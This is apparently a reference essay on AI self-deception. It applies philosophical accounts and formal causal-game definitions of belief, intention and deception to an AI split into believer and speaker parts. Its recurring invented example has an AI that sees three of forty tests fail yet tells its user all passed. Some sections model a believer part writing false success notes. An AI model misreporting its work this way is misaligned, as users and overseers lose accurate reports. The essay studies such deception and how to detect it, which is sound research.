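# Self-deception when one AI system is modelled as a believer and a speaker

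## What makes self-deception paradoxical, and what is a causal game?

Self-deception is holding, or at least professing, a false view because a wish or a fear favours it, despite having evidence that the view is false. Philosophers have long argued over whether this is possible, because a deceiver ordinarily knows something that the victim does not, and in self-deception they are the same person. The question now also arises for artificial intelligence. Computer scientists have formally defined what it takes for one agent to deceive another, where an agent is (roughly) anything that chooses its actions for the sake of some outcome. But a modeller need not describe an AI system as a single agent. If the modeller splits it into a part that forms beliefs and a part that produces output, the definitions may apply inside the system.

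### A failed task and a report of success

In an invented example, an AI system repairs a faulty program and then runs forty tests on it, three of which fail. The system has the log of the failures. Researchers who examine the system's internals find a quantity that is high after failures and low after passes, and this time it is high. The system then reports to its user that all forty tests passed.

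The system might be mistaken. Perhaps the quantity reflects the log but doesn't affect the system's behaviour, in which case the report is simply wrong. The system might instead be lying. If it goes on to keep a backup of the old program, which it does only after failed repairs, then it is acting on the failure while telling the user that the repair succeeded, probably to win the user's approval. We might call the system "self-deceived" in a case between these two, where it has registered the failure and isn't trying to manipulate the user, but the mismatch between what it registered and what it reported is not an accident.

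The mismatch alone can't settle which of these it is. This is a problem for lie detectors for language models, which often look for exactly this kind of mismatch. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a key strategy in the study of neural networks' inner workings, in which researchers try to identify a model's "beliefs" from its internal states and then compare them with its output. The paper also describes the temptation to weaken the definition of lying or deception until AI systems can meet it without the mental states or communicative abilities that traditional accounts require. Under a weak enough definition, the forty-test system would be self-deceived by stipulation, and we would have learned nothing. We therefore start with the ordinary definition, without weakening it.

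### Deceiving someone else

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, finds this much too broad. A white object that looks red in a certain light would count as a deceiver, and so would Steffi, who mistakenly but in good faith tells Paul that there is no philosophy talk on Friday. Some philosophers accept that result, but many reject it and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs, whether intentionally or not. The traditional correction adds that the deceiver causes the false belief intentionally, and knows or believes it to be false.

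The requirement that the deceiver believe the opposite may be a little too strong. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. Michael seems to have deceived Gertrude, though he never believed the bridge was dangerous. Mahon does not think the example is decisive. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition allows for such cases by requiring only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) use the same condition for artificial agents in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The working definition is then that A deceives B about a proposition p when A intentionally causes B to believe p, p is false, and A does not believe p.

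"Deceive" is a success verb, so an attempt that fools nobody is not deception. Deception does not require words. Someone who wants to catch a thief may deceive the thief by packing a bag as though leaving on holiday. The traditional definition covers anything that can have beliefs, possibly including dogs and infants, so it does not rule out part of a computer program, though it remains an open question whether such a part can have beliefs.

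Some philosophers add the condition that a deceiver must cause the false belief by producing evidence for it. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing that there are vampires in England, they deny that Andrew has deceived him, because Andrew produced no evidence. If Andrew instead writes a book of supposed proof that English vampires exist, and Ben reads it and believes it, Andrew has deceived him. The difference could easily matter for software, where one component can overwrite another's memory without providing any evidence.

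### One person in both roles

The obvious way to define self-deception is to make A and B the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) calls this the traditional model. One attraction of the model is that it separates self-deception from honest error, since the self-deceiver brings about the false belief on purpose. It also explains why people hold self-deceivers responsible for deceiving themselves. But the model has two requirements, each of which leads to a paradox: the self-deceiver must hold contradictory beliefs, and she must intentionally produce in herself a belief she takes to be false.

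Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, uses the example of a businesswoman whose firm is heading for failure. She has the intelligence to read the signs, but she wants the firm to succeed and would be ashamed if it didn't, so she maintains that things are picking up and even takes out a loan. Let p be "my business will survive". The static paradox, which concerns her state of mind, then goes like this:

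1. She deceives herself into believing p.
2. A deceiver believes not-p, on the traditional definition.
3. The victim of a deception believes p.
4. She is both deceiver and victim, so she believes p and believes not-p.

Step 4 is odd, but it isn't a contradiction as it stands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* reports that the philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished believing two contradictory propositions from believing one proposition that contradicts itself. A person might believe two contradictory propositions by never considering them together. Her state of mind is impossible only if she holds both beliefs at the same time and is fully aware of both. An official might forge her own diary to hide a crime, forget the forgery, and a year later read the diary and believe she is innocent. She would have deceived herself without ever holding both beliefs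 at once. But most cases of self-deception aren't spread over time like this. For example, a philosopher can persuade himself that his article is excellent while he is still reading the accurate criticisms in the rejection letter.

Carson's weaker condition makes the static paradox worse. (This comparison is this reference's own.) If a deceiver need only fail to believe p, then the businesswoman as deceiver does not believe p, and as victim she does. If both hold at once, the description of her is contradictory, rather than her beliefs. It therefore doesn't help to suppose that she keeps her beliefs apart or is unaware of one of them, because nobody can both believe and not believe the same thing at the same time and in the same sense.

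The dynamic paradox concerns how someone becomes self-deceived. Deception is intentional, so the businesswoman must intend to make herself believe that the firm will survive, although she thinks it won't. People usually know their own intentions, so when she dwells on one good day of sales, she knows that she is doing it to convince herself and that the day shows very little. Knowing this, she shouldn't be convinced. The plan can work only if she is unaware of it, so it is hard to see how one person could carry out the deception and also fall for it.

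An answer to one paradox may not resolve the other. Suppose the businesswoman has no opinion about the firm's prospects and sets out to acquire a cheerful one. She has no contradictory beliefs, but her plan still seems to work only while she is unaware of it. José Luis Bermúdez and William Talbott defend accounts roughly like this, which keep the intention and drop the contradictory beliefs. Others, including Mark Johnston, keep both beliefs and drop the intention. A minority of philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible or incoherent. Most treat that conclusion as a good reason to revise the traditional model, since self-deception seems so common.

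### Disagreement about the definition

These revisions have left self-deception without an agreed definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers dispute virtually every aspect of it, including which cases are typical.

Alfred Mele's account drops both traditional requirements. In Van Leeuwen's version of it, a person deceives herself if she acquires a false belief, a motive biases how she treats the relevant data, this biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and the data she has better support the opposite belief. The businesswoman meets these conditions without ever believing that her firm will fail. The last condition requires only that she has the evidence, and she has seen the balance sheets and heard the complaints.

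Critics reply that this leaves out a tension they consider characteristic of self-deception. Ellen, for example, says she is doing well in biology, but she never looks at her test results, hurries away when the teacher tries to speak to her, ignores an email about her performance, and dreads opening it. Her behaviour suggests she knows she is doing badly. Mele can answer, perhaps rightly, that a suspicion would explain it just as well. Robert Audi concludes instead that the self-deceiver unconsciously knows the truth and merely *avows* the falsehood. To avow something in this sense is to say it sincerely, whether or not the rest of one's behaviour shows belief in it. An avowal definition requires only one belief, the accurate one, so the static paradox does not arise.

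The price is that avowal explains talk and not much else. The businesswoman took out a loan, and people don't usually borrow money on the strength of something they merely say. Another complaint, which seems to me the more damaging one, is not available in that form, 

or not so easily, to critics who think that anyone who avows a thing already believes it a little: a person who knows the truth and only says otherwise hardly seems deceived.

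Each of these definitions sets different conditions for calling the forty-test system self-deceived. On Audi's view, it needs one belief, that the repair failed, and a sincere report of success, though it is far from obvious what would make a program's report sincere. On Mele's view, it needs a false belief that the tests passed and something like a motive that biased its handling of the log. If the system had avoided running the tests so as not to find out the results, Van Leeuwen would call this wilful ignorance, which he distinguishes from self-deception because the person does not yet have the contrary evidence.

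### Causal games

The formal definitions of deception use a kind of model called a causal game, which consists of a graph (a set of variables with arrows between them) and some numbers. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) developed the framework in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* so that one model could be used to answer questions about strategy as well as cause and effect.

In a small example from Sahbane and colleagues, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. A second agent, the target, sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

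The signaller's strength is a *chance variable*, which nature sets. The two choices are *decision variables*, and the two scores are *utility variables*. An arrow into a decision is an *information link*, which shows what the agent observes before choosing. One information link runs from strength to the signaller's decision, and another runs from the signaller's decision to the target's. The remaining arrows show that the signaller's score depends on strength and both decisions, while the target's score depends on strength and its own decision. No arrow runs from strength to the target's decision, because the target does not observe the signaller's strength.

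A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and it may involve chance. Write $x$ for the strength, $s$ for the signaller's action and $t$ for the target's. Once both agents have policies, $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$, the probability of any course of play is

$$\Pr(x,s,t)=\Pr(x)\,\pi_S(s\mid x)\,\pi_T(t\mid s),$$

and from that one can work out each agent's expected score.

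The usual assumption is that the agents play a *Nash equilibrium*, which *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines as a set of policies in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others'. In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues describe, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks if and only if the signaller retreats. The signaller's scores against that target are easy to check:

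| Signaller's type | Defends | Retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 |

The signaller does better by defending in both rows. The target sees a defence every time and so learns nothing from it. Its best choice is to hold back, which is right nine times in ten, even if it knows that weak signallers defend too. The honest policy, under which only strong signallers defend, is not part of an equilibrium with this target, because a weak signaller would gain a point by defending instead.

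In another equilibrium, the signaller always retreats, and the target attacks only if the signaller defends. A strong signaller gets 2 for retreating and would get 1 for defending, so it retreats, and a weak one would retreat anyway. Because a game can have more than one equilibrium, Hammond and colleagues ask whether a claim holds in all of them.

To *intervene* on a variable is to set it from outside. The simplest kind of intervention fixes the value and deletes the arrows leading into the variable. This differs from observing the value. If the signaller plays honestly and the target sees a retreat, the signaller is certainly weak. If an outsider forces the signaller to retreat, the retreat gives no information about the signaller's strength, and the probability that the signaller is strong is still 0.9. A gentler intervention changes the rule that produces the variable's value instead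 of fixing the value, and may also change what the variable depends on.

When we intervene in a game, we also have to specify which agents know about the intervention. For example, an intervention could force the signaller to retreat in the equilibrium where it always defends. If the target has already chosen its policy and doesn't know about the change, it will attack every time, and its expected score will fall from 0.9 to 0.1. If it learns of the change before choosing a policy, it will ignore the retreat, hold back, and keep its 0.9. (The arithmetic is this reference's own.) Hammond and colleagues call the first case a post-policy intervention and the second a pre-policy intervention. They represent the difference by giving every variable an extra parent in the graph, called a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that produces the variable's value. A *mechanism intervention*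 changes that rule in a way that lets the agents adapt their policies to it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the scheme to cases where an agent knows about some interventions but not others.

In a *structural* causal game, all the randomness is in background variables, so these and the policies together determine everything else. This makes it possible to ask what would have happened in a particular play of the game had something been different. To answer, one works out what values the background variables must have had, makes the change, and recomputes the outcome. For example, when a weak signaller defends, the target would have attacked had it observed the weakness. The formal definitions of belief, intention and deception for these games all rely on comparing what an agent does with what it would have done in other circumstances.

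### Two roles, two agents

The proposal is to assign the two roles in deception to two agents inside one AI system. One agent, the *believer*, takes in evidence and decides what is true. The other, the *speaker*, produces the system's output. In the forty-test case, the believer would read the log and the speaker would write the report, with information links showing what each can see of the other's work. Philosophers such as Davidson and David Pears divided the human mind in response to the same paradoxes, but without causal games. Here the modeller has to write down the graph, the utilities and the policies, and can then calculate whether one part deceives the other. If it does, the whole system counts as self-deceived under the proposal.

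## Can a single agent deceive itself under the formal definition of deception?

A single agent cannot fill both roles in the formal definition of deception, which is why modelling self-deception requires splitting an AI system into a believer and a speaker. The proof takes one line, but the definition still needs explaining because the two-agent model also uses it and because one of its conditions is easier to meet than it looks.

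### Belief, intention and deception

The definitions come from *Honesty is the Best Policy*, by Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli. Sahbane and colleagues restate them in plain language and apply them to the signalling game described above, which they call the war game. The definitions refer only to agents' behaviour, including what they would do in other circumstances.

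An agent *believes* a proposition φ if

1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and
2. it would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.

In the war game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9. It scores 2 if the target holds back and 1 for the action that suits its type, and in equilibrium it always defends. The target attacks only when it sees a retreat. Suppose the signaller is weak but defends, so the target holds back. The target would also have held back if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. So the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

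The target believes this only in a limited sense. It still gives weakness a one-in-ten chance, and counts as believing only because it acts as it would if it were sure.

Roughly, an agent *intentionally causes* an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting, meaning that the agent would be just as happy doing something else if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He knows he will destroy the car but doesn't intend to, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

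For the signaller, the outcome is that the target holds back, and the "something else" is the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. The signaller's expected scores are easy to work out (the arithmetic is this reference's own):

| Signaller's policy | Target attacks if it sees a retreat | Target certain to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 2.8 | 3.0 |

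Honesty currently earns the signaller 0.1 less than bluffing, but it would earn 0.1 more if the target were certain to hold back. The signaller therefore bluffs to make the target hold back.

Ward and colleagues also require the imagined guarantee to cover only the cases it needs to. A strong signaller defends under either policy, so the target holds back regardless, and the guarantee need only cover the weak signaller. Relative to honesty, then, the signaller intentionally causes the target to hold back only when the signaller is weak, which is also the only time the target is wrong.

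With belief and intention in place, S *deceives* T about φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Condition 1 requires S to intend what T does, but not T's false belief, so it is weaker than the traditional requirement of an intention to deceive. Bermúdez draws a related distinction for people in *Self-deception and selectivity*, arguing that a person can intend to bring about a belief in herself without intending to deceive herself.

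The weak signaller meets all three conditions, though Sahbane and colleagues seem to make a slip in concluding this. They support condition 3 by saying that the signaller "does not believe that X = weak". But conditions 2 and 3 concern the same proposition, and the target falsely believes that the signaller is *strong*, so condition 3 requires that the signaller not believe that it is strong. The algorithm in the same paper correctly checks a single φ throughout. The slip doesn't change the conclusion, because the signaller defends regardless of what it observes about its strength and so, under the definition, believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak.

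### An agent that ignores what it observes

This result should seem a little suspicious, because the signaller has just observed that it is weak, and we would ordinarily say that it knows this. Under the behavioural definition, however, it has no belief either way, because its policy ignores the observation. It therefore meets condition 3 whether or not it knows the truth.

An ignorant signaller can therefore meet condition 3 just as well. (The following variants are this reference's own.) Suppose the signaller can't observe its strength. It still defends, and it would still defend if someone told it its strength, so it does not believe that it is strong. With the original scores, the only reason it doesn't count as deceptive is that it fails condition 1. Its obvious alternative is to always retreat, but even if the target were certain to hold back, it would prefer to defend, which scores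 2.9 points against 2.1 for retreating.

A small change to the scores removes that escape. Suppose the signaller earns its extra point for retreating, whatever its type, perhaps because defending uses resources. Against the usual target it gets 2 for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends. If the target were certain to hold back, the signaller would retreat and get 3. It now defends in order to avert an attack, and whenever it is weak, it deceives the target about something it has no information about.

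Some philosophers would accept that result, for the same reason they think Michael deceives Gertrude about the bridge. But suppose a faulty instrument has convinced the signaller that it is strong. It behaves exactly as before, so it still "does not believe" that it is strong. The definition therefore counts its honest mistake as deception, which hardly anyone would accept.

The problem arises from considering only one decision, which the fact does not affect. If the signaller also had to decide whether to send for reinforcements, and would do so only if it believed it was weak, its choice would reveal that belief. In the forty-test case, the backup of the old program reveals the agent's belief in the same way. A modeller who wants condition 3 to mean anything like disbelief should include at least one decision that depends on what the agent believes about the fact, and then specify at which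 decision the agent has the belief.

### One agent in both roles

If S and T are the same agent, A, then condition 2 requires that A believes φ, and condition 3 requires that A does not believe φ. No agent can meet both conditions, so no agent can deceive itself under this definition.

This argument, which is also this reference's own, holds for any graph, scores, proposition or policy. It also holds if the agent randomises, because the background variables in a structural causal game include any random source an agent uses. Once those variables and the policies are fixed, A either meets the definition of belief or doesn't.

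The traditional model of self-deception requires only that an agent hold two conflicting beliefs, not that it both hold and lack the same belief. Replacing condition 3 with "S believes not-φ" may therefore seem to let a single agent qualify.

It wouldn't, at least for a single decision. Write $d$ for what the agent actually does, $d_{\varphi}$ for what it would do had it observed that φ is true, and $d_{\neg\varphi}$ for what it would do had it observed that φ is false. Then

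- A believes φ when $d=d_{\varphi}$ and $d\neq d_{\neg\varphi}$;
- A believes not-φ when $d=d_{\neg\varphi}$ and $d\neq d_{\varphi}$.

The conditions for believing a claim and for believing its negation contradict each other. For example, the businesswoman signs for the loan. She would have signed had she known that her firm would survive, and she wouldn't have signed had she known that it would fail. She therefore believes that it will survive. She can't also believe, at the same decision, that it will fail, because that belief would require her not to sign. Any doubts she has while signing don't count as a belief, because the definition infers belief from what she does. Davidson's suggestion that people keep contradictory beliefs apart doesn't help, because under this definition she has only one of the two beliefs.

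The result is the same if belief comes in degrees. Mele (1998) suggests in *Real Self-Deception* that readers who prefer degrees of belief should count someone as believing whatever she believes to a degree above 0.5. If her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, those for φ and not-φ add up to 1, so they can't both exceed 0.5 and she can't count as believing both.

Condition 1 also stops working as a test when the signaller and the target are one agent with one decision. To find out whether the signaller intends the target to hold back, we fix the target's decision and ask what the signaller would then choose. Here, fixing the target's decision also fixes the signaller's, so there is nothing left to choose. One could say that every policy is then "just as good" as every other, since none has any effect, but then every agent would intentionally cause everything it does, and condition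 1 would exclude nobody. In the version by Ward and colleagues, the question becomes whether A would be content to do something else if that were guaranteed to result in A doing what it actually does, which makes no sense. They also prove that an agent's decision must be a cause of whatever the agent intentionally causes, according to the agent's own model of the world. Since a decision isn't a cause of itself, an agent can't intentionally cause its own decision in this sense.

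Both problems would go away if the deceiving and the being deceived happened at different decisions.

### Forgetting between decisions

Suppose that an agent holds its beliefs at a particular decision. It could then not believe φ at an earlier decision and believe φ at a later one, without contradiction.

Agent A must forget something between the two decisions. If A observed at the earlier decision that φ is false and remembers this at the later one, it then acts as an agent that has observed that φ is false, so it can't believe φ.

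*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) defines forgetting for a family of models that includes causal games. An agent has perfect recall if its decisions can be ordered so that each has information links from all the earlier decisions and from everything the agent observed when making them. An agent is *forgetful* if some of these links are missing and it has separate rules for the decisions concerned. It is *absent-minded*, which doesn't matter here, if it uses one rule for several decisions because it can't tell whether it has already made one of them.

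Mele has an example that fits. Ike, a forgetful prankster, likes to put false entries in his friends' diaries. One day he writes in his own diary that he was particularly brilliant in class, knowing that he wasn't and counting on forgetting this. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Mele accepts that Ike has intentionally deceived himself.

This reference's own version of the Ike example uses the war game's numbers. Ike is ready for an exam nine times out of ten. Today he can tell whether he is ready, and he writes either "ready" or "not ready" in his diary. When he later reads the entry, he has forgotten everything else and must decide whether to revise. Today's Ike hates the thought of revising, so he gets 2 points if later Ike rests, and 1 point for a truthful entry. Later Ike cares about the exam, so he gets 1 point for revising if he is unready or resting if he is ready. These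 are the war game's scores with new labels, so the same policies are in equilibrium. Today's Ike always writes "ready", and later Ike rests unless he reads "not ready", so today's Ike deceives later Ike the one time in ten that he is unready.

The trick still works if Ike later remembers that he always writes "ready", as long as he forgets whether the entry was true. He then learns nothing from the entry, but he rests anyway because of the nine-in-ten chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar human case, in which an atheist sets out to make herself believe in God because it is a good bet, succeeds, and still remembers the plan. She concludes that God's grace led her to the truth by a misguided path.

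This example depends on Ike's preferences changing as well as on his losing his memory. Suppose instead that he adds the two sets of scores together and cares about the total on both days. If he is unready, resting is worth 2 points to him and revising 1, so later Ike would rest even if he knew the truth. He would act the same whether or not he was ready, so under the formal definition he has no belief about it, true or false. Today's Ike gains nothing by lying, so he writes a truthful entry and gets the point for it.

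The same result holds with other numbers, provided that no other agents are involved and later Ike is ignorant only of whether φ is true. To have a false belief that φ, later Ike must be disposed to act differently if he learns that φ is false, and he would do so because he would then prefer the different action. If today's Ike has the same preferences, he would prefer that action too, so he has no reason to stop later Ike from finding out. An agent therefore has a motive to deceive its later self only if the later self has different preferences as well as a bad memory. In a causal game, however, an agent is defined as something that picks its policy to maximise a single sum of utilities, so an "agent" that maximises one sum today and another next month counts as two agents.

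(Mele's Ike might simply like the idea of having fooled himself. But then the payoff comes from the false belief and not from anything he does because of it, and belief isn't a variable to which these games can attach a score.)

Forgetting can also remove the equilibrium. Fox and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which Bob submits a move in advance and has to confirm it on the day, after he has forgotten it. If the two moves differ, he forfeits. When Bob randomises separately at each decision, the game has no Nash equilibrium. It has one if he can randomise once at the start over complete plans and follow the plan he draws, but this requires him to remember more.

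Forgetting is a poor account of ordinary self-deception. Mele uses Ike to show how odd a case has to be before intentional self-deception becomes unproblematic. Forgetting also doesn't fit the forty-test system, which still has the log available when it writes its report. Ike's diary would be a reasonable model only of a system that summarises its earlier work, discards the original, and continues from the summary.

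### Mele's account

The other way to keep a single agent is to drop the formal definition of deception and ask only how the false belief came about. Mele (2012) does this in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, which adds two conditions to the four given earlier (a false belief, motivated bias in treating the data, a normal causal link from the bias to the belief, and data that better support the opposite). He proposes that all six together are enough for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief.

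The fifth condition is that the self-deceiver consciously believes there is a significant chance that she is wrong. This is a concession to critics who think self-deception involves an inner tension, and Mele doesn't think it necessary. The sixth is that she reaches the belief by reflective, critical reasoning, and wrongly thinks that this reasoning was properly directed. This excludes cases like a hungry cat who mistakes a noise for food falling into her bowl. Mele doesn't think the fourth condition, about which belief the data support, is necessary either. His example is Betty, a campaign worker who hopes that her candidate isn't sexist and looks for evidence that he isn't. Mele calls her self-deceived even if she finds so much of this evidence, and misses so much of the rest, that what she has favours her belief.

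This requires a motive, but not a second agent. In a causal game, the agent's utility is the obvious stand-in for a motive, which suggests testing whether the agent's credence (its degree of belief) changes when the stakes change but the evidence stays fixed.

Psychologists have tested something similar in people. Mele describes a study by Ziva Kunda in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine puts women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little, and less convinced than the men, whom the article didn't threaten. Among the men, the heavy consumers were, if anything, slightly more convinced. When another version described a milder hazard, the gap between the two groups of women disappeared. People who read the same evidence therefore differed in how convinced they were, depending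 on their personal stakes.

For the forty-test system, suppose that the repair was as likely as not to work, and that a log with three failures is four times as likely after a failed repair as after a successful one. (Tests sometimes fail for unrelated reasons. All the numbers here are this reference's own.) The system's credence that the repair worked should then be

$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 4}=0.2,$$

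whatever it stands to gain. Let it lose 1 point for reporting a success that turns out to be false, and get nothing for keeping quiet. With low stakes it gains 1 point for correctly reporting a success, and with high stakes it gains 9. It pays to report success when the system's credence is above 0.5 in the low-stakes case, but above only 0.1 in the high-stakes case.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
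|---|---|---|
| Credence needed to report success | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unbiased system | credence 0.2, keeps quiet | credence 0.2, reports success |
| Biased system | credence 0.2, keeps quiet | credence 0.6, reports success |

The two systems make the same reports. The unbiased one thinks the repair probably failed, but gambles because the prize is worth the risk. The biased one has come to think the repair probably worked, as though the log were six times more favourable than it is.

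Behavioural belief doesn't distinguish the biased system from the unbiased one. At high stakes, both report success, would have reported it if they had observed that the repair worked, and would have kept quiet if they had observed that it failed. Both therefore "believe" that the repair worked, although the unbiased system's credence is only 0.2. A tester has to measure credence with a decision whose stakes are fixed. An even bet of 1 point on the repair would do, as long as its payoff is added to the system's other payoffs. The unbiased system always declines the bet, and the biased one accepts it when the main prize is large.

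The tester should assign rewards at random and tell the system so. If the tester offered large rewards only for difficult repairs, the size of the reward would be evidence about whether the repair worked, and even an unbiased system should respond to it. A system that is overconfident by the same amount at every level of reward shows no motivated bias. It has what psychologists call a cold bias, like that of people who think more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter because words that begin with "r" are easier to recall. The test also misses Betty, whose motive affected what evidence she collected. Detecting her bias would require letting the agent gather its own evidence and seeing how its search changes with the stakes.

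### Selectivity and the missing deceiver

Mele's fifth condition partly answers critics who say his account lacks a tension. Another objection, the *selectivity problem*, is that motives bias belief only some of the time. Don deceives himself into believing that a journal was wrong to reject his article. Shortly before, he wanted just as badly to believe that the article was finished, and his evidence was no worse, but he kept revising it for another week. Talbott explains the difference by saying that Don decided to deceive himself only about the rejection, so the account has to include intention again.

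Mele replies that something must explain why Don formed the intention only once, and that this might explain the bias directly. Perhaps Don was afraid of submitting an unfinished paper, and had no comparable fear of misjudging the referees. More generally, Mele thinks that people need less evidence for a conclusion when wrongly accepting it would do little harm and wrongly rejecting it would do a lot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of a man accused of treason. The man's parents would suffer terribly if they wrongly concluded that he was guilty, while his staff at the CIA would be in danger if they wrongly concluded that he was innocent, so the two groups may well reach different conclusions even if both hope that he is innocent. Bermúdez isn't persuaded, since people don't deceive themselves every time one error would do more harm than the other.

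Mele seems to have the stronger argument, because an intention that appears on some occasions and not on others needs explaining as much as the bias it was supposed to explain. The question is also easier to answer for a computer program than for Don, since a tester can vary the stakes one at a time and see which ones change the program's credence.

Mele's account also contains no deceiver, which is a more awkward problem for anyone who began with the formal definition. Some critics say that he describes wishful thinking or motivated belief, and that neither should be called self-deception. Mele can reply that "deceived" often just means "mistaken", and that familiar cases of self-deception look much more like Sid, who takes a classmate's refusals to date him as signs that she is playing hard to get, than like Ike with his diary. He may be right about people, but a single agent that meets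 all of Mele's conditions still doesn't deceive itself in the sense in which the signaller deceives the target, because that sense requires a separate deceiver.

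## When does one part of a system deceive the other in a two-agent model?

A two-agent model provides the separate deceiver that a single agent lacks, but it doesn't guarantee that one part deceives the other. A part can deceive only by acting, so the modeller first has to work out which part's actions affect the other.

### Where the influence runs

One of three possibilities in the forty-test case is that the believer misleads the speaker. The believer reads the log and passes on a summary that omits the three failures. The speaker, working only from that summary, tells the user that all forty tests passed. The speaker is sincere because it believes what it reports.

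The speaker may also mislead the believer. This can happen when the system saves the speaker's report in a log or memory, or rereads its own earlier text, and the believer later consults the report instead of the test results. A causal graph can't contain loops, so a model of this case needs a decision by the believer that comes after the speaker's.

Neither part deceives the other if both know about the failures, the speaker tells the user otherwise, and nothing the speaker writes returns to the believer. This is an ordinary lie to the user rather than self-deception.

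| Deceived party | Causal path | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | believer's note → speaker's report | sincerely reports a falsehood |
| Believer | speaker's report → log or memory → believer's later judgement | accepts its own false report |
| User only | speaker's report → user's decision | lies |

Researchers can't tell these cases apart by looking for a mismatch between internal states and output. If the speaker has misled the believer, a researcher who looks afterwards may find no mismatch, because the believer now agrees with the report.

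### The believer misleads the speaker

The war game of Sahbane and colleagues becomes a model of the misled speaker if we change the labels. (The relabelling, the variants and the arithmetic in what follows are this reference's own, unless a source is named.) A repair succeeds with probability 0.9. The believer sees the result and writes a note, either "success" or "failure". The speaker reads the note but not the result, and reports success or failure to the user. Their scores are

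$$U_B=2\,[\text{report is success}]+[\text{note matches result}],\qquad U_S=[\text{report matches result}],$$

where a bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The believer mostly wants good news to go out, perhaps because training rewarded reported successes, and cares a little about accurate notes. The speaker cares only about accuracy.

Suppose the speaker repeats whatever it reads. After a successful repair, the believer gets 3 points for writing "success" and 0 for writing "failure". After a failed repair, it gets 2 points for "success" and 1 for "failure", so it always writes "success".

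The speaker can do no better than repeat the note. Like the target in the war game, it gets no information from a signal that never varies, so its best option is to go by the usual rate of success. How it would respond to a "failure" note doesn't affect its score, because it never receives one. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, with expected scores of 0.9 points for the speaker and 2.9 for the believer.

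Now take a run in which the repair fails, and check the three conditions for deception.

1. *The believer intentionally causes the speaker's decision.* By the war game's arithmetic, accurate notes would pay it better if the speaker were certain to report success after failures anyway, but not otherwise. The believer writes the false note to get the false report.
2. *The speaker has a false belief.* It reports success, as it would have done had it seen the repair succeed. Had it seen the repair fail, it would have reported failure, because that would have earned it the point.
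3. *The believer does not believe that the repair worked.* It writes the same note whatever it sees, so at this decision it has no belief about the repair.

The believer therefore deceives the speaker in every failed run, and in no others.

Condition 3 is too easily met here, as it was in the war game, and the believer has no belief. We can fix this by also giving the believer half a point for keeping the backup of the old program after a failed repair or deleting it after a successful one. The believer keeps the backup when the repair fails and would have deleted it if the repair had succeeded, so when it makes that decision it believes that the repair failed.

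This works only if the speaker can't see the backup. If it can, keeping the backup reveals the failure. After a failure, the believer can then get at most 1.5 points by keeping the backup and writing an accurate note, or 2 by deleting the backup and keeping the failure secret, so it deletes the backup. It then acts the same way whatever the result, so it again doesn't count as having a belief under the behavioural definition. A deceiving part shows that it knows the truth only if it can act on the truth where the other part can't see.

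### A second equilibrium with the same reports

The war game's other equilibrium, in which the signaller always retreats, becomes a perverse convention here. The believer always writes "failure". The speaker reports success when it reads "failure", and would report failure if it read "success". The user still sees a report of success every time.

After a failed repair, the note is now accurate, but the speaker still falsely believes that the repair worked. The believer would have written the same note under a policy of accurate notes, so it does nothing in that run to bring about the false report. Condition 1 therefore fails relative to honesty, and there is no deception. This means that deception can be present or absent with the same scores, information and reports.

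Game theorists have a standard reason to doubt this second equilibrium. Under the *intuitive criterion*, the receiver of an unexpected message should consider which senders could gain by sending it. Suppose the speaker unexpectedly reads "success". After a failed repair, the believer already gets 3 and could get at most 2 by writing "success". After a successful repair, it gets 2 and could get 3. Only a believer that had seen a success would have a reason to write the note, so the speaker should believe it. The believer will then write "success" after successes, which ends the convention.

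The deceptive equilibrium passes the same test, because only a believer that had seen a failure could gain from sending an unexpected "failure" note. This makes it the more plausible of the two equilibria for agents that reason about each other. It is less clear whether the test applies to parts of a trained program, which may never have tried the unexpected note.

### Does the note change the speaker's mind?

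One might object that the believer hardly does anything. Even without a note, the speaker would report success, because repairs usually work. The believer keeps the speaker from learning about the failure, which seems closer to withholding information than to giving false information.

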